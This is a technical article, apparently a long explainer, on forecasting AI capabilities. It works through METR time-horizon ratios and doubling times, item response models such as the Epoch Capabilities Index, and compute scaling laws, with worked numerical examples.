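The target's length also depends on who does the work. METR's human times come from people new to the code, much like a freelancer or a new employee. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. A job that takes a maintainer 4 hours might therefore count as 20 to 72 hours on METR's scale. At four months per doubling, a forecaster who enters 4 hours in the formula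 would predict success 9 to 17 months too early.

### The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

Because METR fits each model its own slope, its results offer a simple test for a parallel shift. The ratio of the two horizons depends only on the slope:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(1.39/β)

A slope of 0.9 gives a ratio of about 3, a slope of 0.6 gives 5, and a slope of 0.4 gives 11. If each generation shifts the whole curve without changing its slope, the ratio stays the same. If newer models gain more on long tasks than on short ones, the curve flattens and the ratio rises.

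The ratio of 50% to 80% horizons was steady up to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, and that they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for 50% horizons. Over the six years from GPT-2 to o3, that difference in doubling time would change the ratio by only about a tenth. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for the next generation. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. For o3, they were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. The difference between these ratios means little given the uncertainty in each horizon.

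METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, looked different: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 11. Its 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's, while its 80% horizon was barely longer. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the model improved on long tasks but hardly became more reliable on shorter ones, which is not a parallel shift.

These ratios all predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation. Regularisation penalises extreme parameter values in a statistical fit and typically pulls slopes towards zero. Too strong a penalty would make the curves too flat and the ratios too large, so ratios from before and after the correction should not be compared.

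Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours when Cotra discussed it two days after the correction. If the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon were 5, like those of the earlier models, its 80% horizon would be about 2 hours 25 minutes. If the ratio were 11, it would be about 65 minutes. The ratio affects forecasts of reliable performance because models would reach 80% success on a given task 14 months after 50% success if the ratio were 11, but 9 months after if it were 5.

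Nguyen and Fithian, using data up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, got a better fit with one slope shared by all models than with a separate slope for each. Much of the variation in slope therefore seems to be noise, and a forecaster would do better to use one ratio for all models than each model's own. However, their comparison covers all the models together, so it could miss a flattening that affected only the newest few.

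The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the models. The same model will have a flatter curve and a higher ratio on a suite where tasks of equal length vary more in difficulty. The nonlinear link between human time and AI difficulty has a similar effect, because the curvature affects the slope of a straight-line fit. The fairest comparison is between models that METR ran on the same tasks and analysed in the same way.

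Forecasts of when AI will reach still higher reliability depend even more on the slope. With a slope of 0.6, a 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which adds 31 months to the forecast at four months per doubling. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

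### How the doubling time has changed

METR announced in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues' estimate of 207 days, from a version of the paper that includes o3, has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* recalculated the trend with the larger suite of 228 tasks. It gives these doubling times in days, depending on the release date of the earliest models included:

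| Task suite | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | 196 | 131 | 89 |

The two figures since 2019 agree partly because METR didn't run pre-2023 models on the new tasks and kept their old horizons. For the later periods, the new suite makes progress look about 20% faster. The revision lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

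The effect is clearest with two models, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was released 21 months later. On the original tasks, their horizons were 8.5 and 138 minutes, which is 4.0 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. On the new tasks, their horizons are 3.6 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. METR attributes most of the difference between the two sets of results to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs. Its change of testing software had a smaller effect.

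The measured growth rate depends on the task set. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suspect that the people who estimated times for SWE-bench assumed deep knowledge of the code and so underestimated how long contractors would need, particularly on the easier tasks. That would shorten the measured horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones and make growth look faster than it was.

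Even with a fixed set of tasks, it is hard to tell faster growth from a single jump using only a few data points. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, an August 2025 post, puts the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025 and 185 days in 2024. It adds that a single jump with the release of o3, followed by growth near the historical rate, would also fit the data. The distinction matters for distant targets. If the doubling time stays at seven months, a jump of one doubling brings every later date forward by seven months. If the doubling time falls to four months, each doubling takes three months less, so a target six doublings away arrives 18 months sooner.

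METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, moved the measurements to much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that horizons now double about every 3.6 months (about 110 days) and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time falls between the Time Horizon 1.1 doubling times since 2023 and since 2024, so the update confirms fast growth but doesn't show that growth has sped up again.

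A rough check gives a similar rate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September with a horizon of about 40 hours. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But if the horizon of Opus 4.6 was really at the lower end of its confidence interval (5.3 hours), the doubling time was 2.4 months, and if it was at the upper end (66 hours), the horizon shrank between the two models. Two models are too few to establish a growth rate when either horizon is this uncertain.

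A working month of 167 hours is 2.1 doublings from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026. The trend reaches it in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in late 2027 if it doubles every seven months. Kwa and colleagues, extrapolating from the data up to early 2025, had expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The faster rate may not apply to other kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields automatically, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. METR's horizon tasks can also be checked automatically. For work that is harder to check, such as tasks that require judgment, a forecaster needs a separate estimate of both the horizon and its growth.

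### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. As models improve, the second group shrinks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Above that level, the horizon depends heavily on the fitted slope. Suppose a model solves 70% of 16-hour tasks and METR has hardly any longer ones. A slope of 0.6 puts the 50% horizon at 43 hours, and a slope of 0.4 puts it at 70 hours. These horizons are 0.7 doublings apart, or almost three months of progress at the recent rate, even though the success rate on the tasks METR ran is the same in both cases.

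Adding tasks has reduced the uncertainty in horizon estimates, but only briefly. On the original suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added more long tasks, which reduced this to 2.3 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, it was 5.5 times.

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and Faisal reports that most human times in the November 2026 suite are estimates too. The newer suite addresses the shortage of tasks at the relevant lengths, but those lengths are less certain.

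A deeper problem is that extra length may not make very long tasks harder in the way it does shorter ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could solve them separately. Cotra argues that most months-long software projects are partly like this, because teams divide them into pieces that take days or weeks. In the extreme case, a model that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and its time horizon would rise far above the trend. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

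Training on longer tasks could slow the growth of time horizons. In the discussion of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a commenter points out that if models are learning to do eight-month tasks, a single attempt might take longer than two months, which would make it hard for horizons to keep doubling every two months. Neither argument includes a measurement of the effect's size, so both widen the range of plausible dates for month-long tasks without showing which way to move the central estimate.

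### What a 50% chance means for a single task

A 50% success rate could mean that the model has an even chance on every task of a given length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR's data lie in between. METR reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The pattern was less extreme for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Cotra, of the 19 software tasks of over eight hours, it solved 4 reliably, 10 some of the time, and 5 never.

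This limits how much a user gains by running the model again. If each GPT-5 attempt had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, three attempts would solve about 88% of the tasks. With METR's three groups, and a 50% chance per attempt on each task in the mixed group, three attempts would solve only about 63%.

It also changes what a forecast date means for a particular task. In the earlier example, the horizon reaches 64 hours after 16 months. If all 64-hour tasks were equally hard, the model would then have a 50% chance of solving each one. At the other extreme, a model always or never solves a given task, and the curve shows the share of tasks it can solve. In that case, with a slope of 0.6, models would solve a fifth of the 64-hour tasks within about 7 months, while another fifth would remain unsolved after 25. For a company interested in one specific 64-hour project, the forecast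 date would have about a 40% chance of being wrong by more than 9 months, even if the horizon and the doubling time were exactly right.

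## Forecasting with item response models

A time horizon treats all four-hour tasks as equally hard for an AI model, although models solve some of them every time and others never. Item response models give each task its own difficulty, estimated from the pattern of successes and failures. They don't require human completion times, so a forecaster can apply them to any benchmark with enough published results.

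### How the Rasch model fills in missing results

The Rasch model, logit(p) = θ − b, can predict an unmeasured result if the existing results overlap. Suppose model X solves 73% of tier A and 27% of tier B, while model Y has attempted only tier B and solves half of it. X's scores are +1 and −1 logits, so tier B is 2 logits harder than tier A. Y is 1 logit ahead of X on tier B, so it should score +2 logits, or 88%, on tier A. Statistical software does this for hundreds of models and tasks at once by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

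This calculation uses only differences, so X and Y could have abilities of 0 and 1 or of 100 and 101. It is therefore meaningless to say that Y is 1% or infinitely more able than X.

Because every task in the Rasch model has the same discrimination, a model's ability depends only on how many tasks it solves. If two models attempt the same 100 tasks and each solves 60, they get the same ability, even if they solve different ones.

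### What a free discrimination changes

The two-parameter model, logit(p) = a(θ − b), gives each task its own discrimination a, so success on a task with a higher a counts for more. Suppose two tasks both have difficulty 0, but one has a = 2 and the other has a = 0.5. An AI model that solves only the first gets an estimated ability of about +0.86, and one that solves only the second gets about −0.86, although both score 50%. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, warns that such differences are easy to misinterpret when the theory behind them is unstated.

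The unit of the scale also becomes arbitrary, because doubling every discrimination while halving every ability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged. A statistician has to fix both the zero and the unit by convention, and after that only comparisons between gaps have meaning.

More importantly for forecasting, the curves for different tasks can cross. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works, gives an example with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale:

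| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 but easier for a model at 150. Those 10 points add 0.8 logits on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI. Changing WeirdML's difficulty would shift its curve sideways but couldn't make it as steep as ARC-AGI's, so no fixed step in difficulty has the same effect on both benchmarks as a new model generation. Difficulty and model generation are exactly interchangeable only among tasks with equal discrimination.

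This differs from METR's time-horizon fits, where the free slope belongs to the model and not to the task.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Most public results are overall scores, without the answers to individual questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore treats each whole benchmark as one item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

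C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A benchmark whose questions range from very easy to very hard has a shallow slope, because its score rises gradually as models improve.

The paper fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the scale depends on models that took more than one benchmark and so link them. In data from Epoch AI, for example, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a practice version of the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath. These scores are 2.7 logits apart, which would be the distance between the benchmarks if they had equal slopes. Older models link the practice AIME to easier tests in the same way, and a chain of such links makes it possible to compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

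The researchers set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit doesn't use release dates, but the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending that linear trend gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

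To make this number easier to interpret, the researchers converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion formula fits well for the models METR had tested (R² = 0.85), but those models' horizons were at most a few hours. The conversion is also exponential, so an error of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by a factor of 1.45.

The forecast assumes that one number describes each model, that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, and that capability keeps rising in a straight line. The last assumption has already failed once. The researchers calculated that a line drawn in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. When they allowed the slope to change once, the best fit had it rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024. Over three years, a rate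 of 0.69 adds about 0.4 units more than a rate of 0.55, which makes the resulting time horizon almost five times as long.

Forecasters could look for such accelerations as they happen and update the forecast. In simulations, the paper's method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a reported acceleration on its own is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

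### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Suppose the best model, at ECI 166, scores 2% on a new benchmark, or −3.9 in logits. If the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, its difficulty is about 185, 18.5 points above the model. If it is as shallow as WeirdML, its difficulty is about 215, almost 49 points above the model. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a model would reach 50% in 16 months in the steep case and 42 months in the shallow one. Weaker models' scores don't help to choose between the two slopes, because they are near zero in both cases.

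This explains the uncertainty, but the bias towards overestimating difficulty also arises because the Rosetta Stone paper's fit minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. If the actual score is 2%, a difficulty that is far too high might predict 0.1%, which hardly increases the total error, while one that is too low might predict 20%, which increases it a lot. The data therefore rule out low difficulties much more firmly than high ones.

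The problem shrinks once a model scores in the middle of the range. A score of 40% at ECI 166 implies a difficulty of 168 with the steep slope and 171 with the shallow one. The two forecasts of when a model will score 50% are then less than three months apart.

### The Bayesian revision of the index

The ECI applies the Rosetta Stone method to a growing set of results, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index, and Emilia Álvarez published a Bayesian version on 4 November 2026, according to Barry's Epoch AI profile page. They wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and a way to compare models directly.

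The error bars in the Rosetta Stone paper showed how far a model's capability could move before the overall fit became 5% worse. They indicate how sensitive the fit is, but not how likely the capability is to fall within a given range. The Bayesian version produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in which more plausible sets appear more often. Epoch AI now reports each model's average capability across these sets and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions are right.

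A forecaster can also run the whole calculation on each set, which gives a distribution of dates. A set that gives the new benchmark a shallow slope will usually also give it a high difficulty, and each date reflects both. This is better than combining separate error bars, which would treat the slope and the difficulty as unrelated. For a benchmark with only low scores, the distribution should have a long late tail, which would make the mean date misleadingly late and the median a better summary.

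The new intervals aren't necessarily narrower than the old ones. Before the revision, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0 with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about six months of progress. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixes their values. Any uncertainty about the real gap between them appears in the intervals of other models. Epoch AI calculates all the intervals assuming a logistic curve and a single capability, so they leave out the risk that either assumption is wrong.

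### From a capability trend to a benchmark score

Take a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 175. In September 2026 the best model was GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 166. This is close to the trend, since starting from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 and adding 14 points a year gives 164.6. The calculation for a later date has three steps:

1. Extend the trend. After 12 months, the best model should have an ECI of 166 + 14 = 180.
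2. Subtract the difficulty and multiply by the slope. With a slope of 0.21, this gives 0.21 × (180 − 175) = 1.05 logits.
3. Convert logits to a score. A value of 1.05 logits is 74%.

The predicted scores for a steep and a shallow benchmark are:

| Months after September 2026 | Best model's ECI | Score with slope 0.08 | Score with slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 166 | 33% | 13% |
| 6 | 173 | 46% | 40% |
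| 12 | 180 | 60% | 74% |
| 18 | 187 | 72% | 93% |

Both scores reach 50% after about eight months, when the best model's ECI equals the difficulty. Reaching 80% takes 13 months on the steep benchmark and 23 months on the shallow one. Forecasting high scores therefore requires a good estimate of the slope as well as the difficulty.

An error of 5 points in the difficulty moves every date by about four months. If the trend of 14 points a year is as uncertain as the one in the Rosetta Stone paper, the true rate could be from about 11.5 to 17, and the date for 50% would range from 6 to 9 months.

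On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing, so the logistic curve has to be rescaled to run from 25% to 100%. A prediction of 50% on the original curve then corresponds to a score of 62.5%.

### Splitting an agent into model and scaffold

On agentic tasks, a score belongs to a model together with its scaffold, so a better scaffold can look like a better model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, separate the two by giving each its own ability:

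P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

Suppose an old model has an ability of 0.5 and a new one has 1.5, while a basic scaffold adds 0 and a better one adds 1. On a task of difficulty 2, the old model with the basic scaffold has an 18% chance of success, and the new model with the better scaffold has a 62% chance. The new model accounts for only 1 logit of this 2-logit gain, since it would have a 38% chance with the basic scaffold. A forecaster who credited the whole gain to the new model would overestimate the improvement between model generations by a factor of two.

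The split also helps combine benchmarks. The same combination of model and scaffold rarely appears on two leaderboards, but the same model or the same scaffold often does. Ge and colleagues used this to combine four programming benchmarks, and their method predicted results for new combinations significantly better than each task's average success rate. It can't make predictions for a model or scaffold missing from the data, so a forecaster still has to estimate the next generation's ability from a trend. It also assumes that a scaffold helps every model by the same number of logits. If scaffolds help stronger models less, the formula will overestimate what a good scaffold adds to a future model.

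### More than one kind of ability

A single capability score can't show that a model is strong at programming and weak at mathematics. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The paper also cites Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was general capability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

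Multidimensional models give each AI several abilities and each task a weight for each of them. With two abilities, the formula is:

logit(p) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Suppose a new generation adds 2 units of coding ability and 0.5 units of mathematical ability. The log-odds of success rise by 2 on a task that depends only on coding, with a weight of 1, and by 1.25 on a task that gives each ability a weight of 0.5. The same generation therefore offsets a larger increase in difficulty on the first task than on the second.

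A single scale does predict most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the Rosetta Stone fit had an average R² of 0.81. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 models to over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and found only two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. All six reasoning benchmarks followed the general reasoning dimension.

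That result provides little evidence about programming or vision, because the dimensions depend on the benchmarks analyzed, and Ai2 used mostly safety tests and reasoning questions. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, against 70% for a method that used only each model's average score on the benchmark. But the simpler method ignores the difficulty of individual questions, so the 9-point improvement doesn't show how much the second dimension contributes.

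More dimensions also require more data. A four-axis index requires estimating four abilities for each model and four weights for each benchmark, but most models have results on only a few benchmarks. Many sets of axes can then fit the scores about equally well. A statistician can choose between them by assuming that each release in a model family improves on the last, but the trend in the index is then partly a result of that assumption.

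For most forecasts, using a separate index for the relevant field is simpler. Epoch AI scores GPT-6 Astra at 170 on mathematics, 4 points above its general score. If scores rise by 14 points a year, starting from 170 instead of 166 moves the forecast for a mathematics benchmark more than three months earlier.

### Whether the intervals are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes from the logistic curve, which the statistician chose. Under that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as 1 unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as 2. Other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently.

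A Rasch model would avoid part of the problem if someone could build benchmarks with equal discrimination. One unit would then always mean the same change in the log-odds of success. Lewis replies that this scale measures how well an AI model answers questions, which needn't be proportional to how capable it is. Without the assumption of a common curve, we can recover only a ranking.

Lewis also suspects that the acceleration of 2024 is partly an artefact. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, and many test the multi-step reasoning that reasoning models excel at. Adding them could make the ability scale favour the new models' strengths and exaggerate their gains. METR's tasks may have a similar fault, because the short ones probably separate models less sharply than the long ones. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker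 evidence than it seems. Lewis calls this argument far from conclusive, since the benchmarks may have become more discriminating and the fit may have correctly allowed for it.

A forecaster can accept much of this argument and still use the scale. Predicting a benchmark score requires a trend that stays straight on the chosen scale and a curve that describes the target benchmark on the same scale, but the scale's units don't have to measure true capability. A commenter on Lewis's essay makes the related point that engineers build models from whatever they can measure and keep checking whether the predictions hold.

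The choice of curve matters for hard tiers, though Lewis considers it a fairly minor issue for the broad trend. It makes little difference in the middle of the range. If the best score rises from 5% to 20% in a year, a logistic curve predicts 54% a year later, and a normal curve, the main alternative, predicts 48%. The difference is larger near zero. If the score rises from 0.1% to 1% in a year, the logistic curve predicts 51% two years later, while the normal curve predicts 21% after two years and about 50% after three. Scores that low are too noisy to show which curve is right.

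### Too few models

Educational tests often have thousands of test-takers, while an AI benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models. To study the effects of this difference, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four ways of fitting item response models in 18,000 simulated conditions derived from six benchmarks. Classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few AI models or when their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

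Adding questions doesn't solve this. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that more questions improved the estimates of models' abilities but did little for the estimates of the questions, which needed more models. In a Rasch model, a task's difficulty has a standard error of at least 2/√N logits, where N is the number of models that attempted it once. With 12 models, the standard error is at least 0.58, so a 95% interval is at least 2.3 logits wide, which is more than one generation in the three-tier example.

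*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used 12 models, a realistic number, to estimate the difficulty of questions in its non-agentic benchmarks. The researchers chose models of widely varying strength and repeated the analysis with each one left out. This shows whether the results depend heavily on any single model, but it can't add the information that more models would provide. Having few models harms forecasts for a whole tier less than forecasts for one task, because random errors in the individual difficulty estimates partly cancel out.

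Forecasters can also get more information from each model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines right-or-wrong results with the probabilities that models assign to answers. Its simulations assume that both kinds of data follow the same curve, which may not be true of real models. Long agentic tasks rarely have a fixed set of answers to assign probabilities to, so a forecaster would have to run each model several times and use its success rate instead. If every model fails a task on every run, more runs can raise the lower limit on the task's difficulty but can't provide an upper limit.

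## Forecasting with scaling laws

A scaling law predicts an AI model's performance before the model exists, whereas an item response model can place it on the ability scale only after someone has tested it. The prediction is based on the resources the developer plans to use for training, usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Using compute as a proxy for model generation assumes that newer models are better mainly because they were trained with more of it.

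### From compute to loss to a score

The forecast has two steps. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%, and a lower loss means better predictions. The first step predicts loss L from compute C:

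L = αC^(−β) + γ

Here γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The second step converts loss into a score on a group of tasks:

score = σ(k(L₀ − L))

L₀ is the loss at which a model solves half of the tasks, so a harder tier has a lower L₀. k sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two more parameters, which let the score start above 0% or level off below 100%.

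Take an invented law, L = 0.5C^(−0.1) + 0.5, where C is compute relative to a small first run. With k = 20, an easier tier at L₀ = 0.90 and a harder one at L₀ = 0.75 would have these scores:

| Compute | Loss | Easier tier | Harder tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 51% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 84% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 95% | 50% |

The harder tier is always 3 logits below the easier one, so difficulty trades against loss at a fixed rate, as the interchangeability assumption requires. Each tenfold increase in compute offsets less difficulty than the last, because the loss curve flattens as it approaches 0.5. The first adds 2.1 logits on both tiers, the second 1.6 and the third 1.3.

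If each generation used ten times the compute of the last, the harder tier would reach 50% two generations after the easier one. A third tier with the same spacing (L₀ = 0.60) would take another four generations. A fourth, at L₀ = 0.45, would never reach 50%, because the loss can't fall below 0.5.

### Hex and the price of a larger board

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra compute a harder task requires. The task was Hex, a two-player game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Larger boards are harder, so board size gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's results. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Jones rated the networks on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, with perfect play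 set at zero.

For each board size, Jones took the best rating achieved at each level of compute. Between random and perfect play, the fitted formula is:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430n − 4400

Here n is the width of the board. Adding one to the width lowers the Elo rating by 430 points, and ten times the compute raises it by 510, so each extra row and column takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times the compute to offset. At that rate, perfect play on a 9×9 board needs over 100,000 times as much compute as on a 3×3 board. Elo ratings also use a logistic curve, so within this range Hex closely fits the interchangeability assumption, with compute in place of generation.

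Curves fitted to small boards also predicted the curves for larger ones, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones added more small boards to the fit. Performance did not jump suddenly as compute or board size changed.

Larger boards also give more warning before agents reach perfect play. Jones states that the compute at which agents first beat random play rises fourfold with each increase in board size, although the paper's fitted parameters imply about twofold. The compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold, so under either figure the gap widens as boards grow. By the fitted parameters, perfect play takes 3 times as much compute as first beating random play on a 3×3 board, and several thousand times as much on a 9×9 board.

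*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling with compute in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, which supports the compute half of the formula. Jones cautioned that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

Two obstacles make it hard to apply the result to language models. First, Jones trained a separate set of networks for each board size, so the factor of 7 is the increase in compute needed to train a new specialist for the next size up, but a forecaster usually wants to know when a single general model will move from easy tasks to hard ones. Second, nobody can measure the difficulty of an unsolved maths problem the way they can measure the width of a board.

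### GPT-4's coding scores

While developing the language model GPT-4, OpenAI tried to forecast the model's results by difficulty tier. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code by fitting a power law to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. The prediction, made shortly after training began, was very accurate.

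OpenAI then predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. For a group of problems, the formula is:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Suppose small models typically solve a group of problems 1% of the time with a ten-thousandth of the final compute, and 10% of the time with a thousandth. The left side of the equation is then 4.6 and 2.3, so it halves with each tenfold increase in compute. At full compute it would be 0.29, which is a pass rate of 75%. A harder group with the same k and twice the α would need ten times as much compute to reach any given pass rate, so it would reach 56% at full compute. When groups share the same k, a difference in difficulty is therefore equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute, but no single multiple works if k differs. The report doesn't give the values of k, so readers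 can't tell whether the groups shared one.

OpenAI sorted the problems into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. The report shows the result for the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest bucket. The report doesn't explain this shortfall, but the formula always approaches 100%, so anything that keeps scores below that, such as a few faulty tests, would cause one.

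The larger gap is at the hard end, where OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the buckets. Because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, it had restricted the fit to problems that every model in it could solve at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore worked on problems that small models could already solve occasionally, but it made no prediction about the hardest ones, where a forecast would have been most useful.

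The report also identifies a type of task for which the method's forecasts could be badly wrong. On Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, accuracy fell with scale across the smaller models and then rose sharply with GPT-4. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted a further fall.

### Whether hard tiers give early warning

Researchers were already disputing sharp turns of this kind. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which they called unpredictable. On some tasks, scores stay flat while compute grows a hundredfold, then rise steeply past some threshold. If this is how models learn hard tasks, a forecaster watching the hard tier gets no warning before scores rise.

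Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring was largely responsible. Their argument, as summarised in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024), is that emergent abilities mostly appear on multiple-choice tests and on tasks where the answer must match exactly. Neither gives credit for getting closer. Suppose all 20 tokens of an answer must be right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently of the others, produces the whole answer about once in a million attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 1% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time. The skill improves steadily, but the score hardly moves until late. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended scores that give partial credit, such as the number of tokens that need correcting.

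For forecasting, the dispute comes down to whether someone can measure progress on a hard task before models start to solve it. One way to do so is to make many attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports success rates for six small models, from 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on two HumanEval problems. The three smallest models never solved the harder problem. The results for the other three were:

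| Parameters | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 billion | 57% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 billion | 80% | 0.81% |

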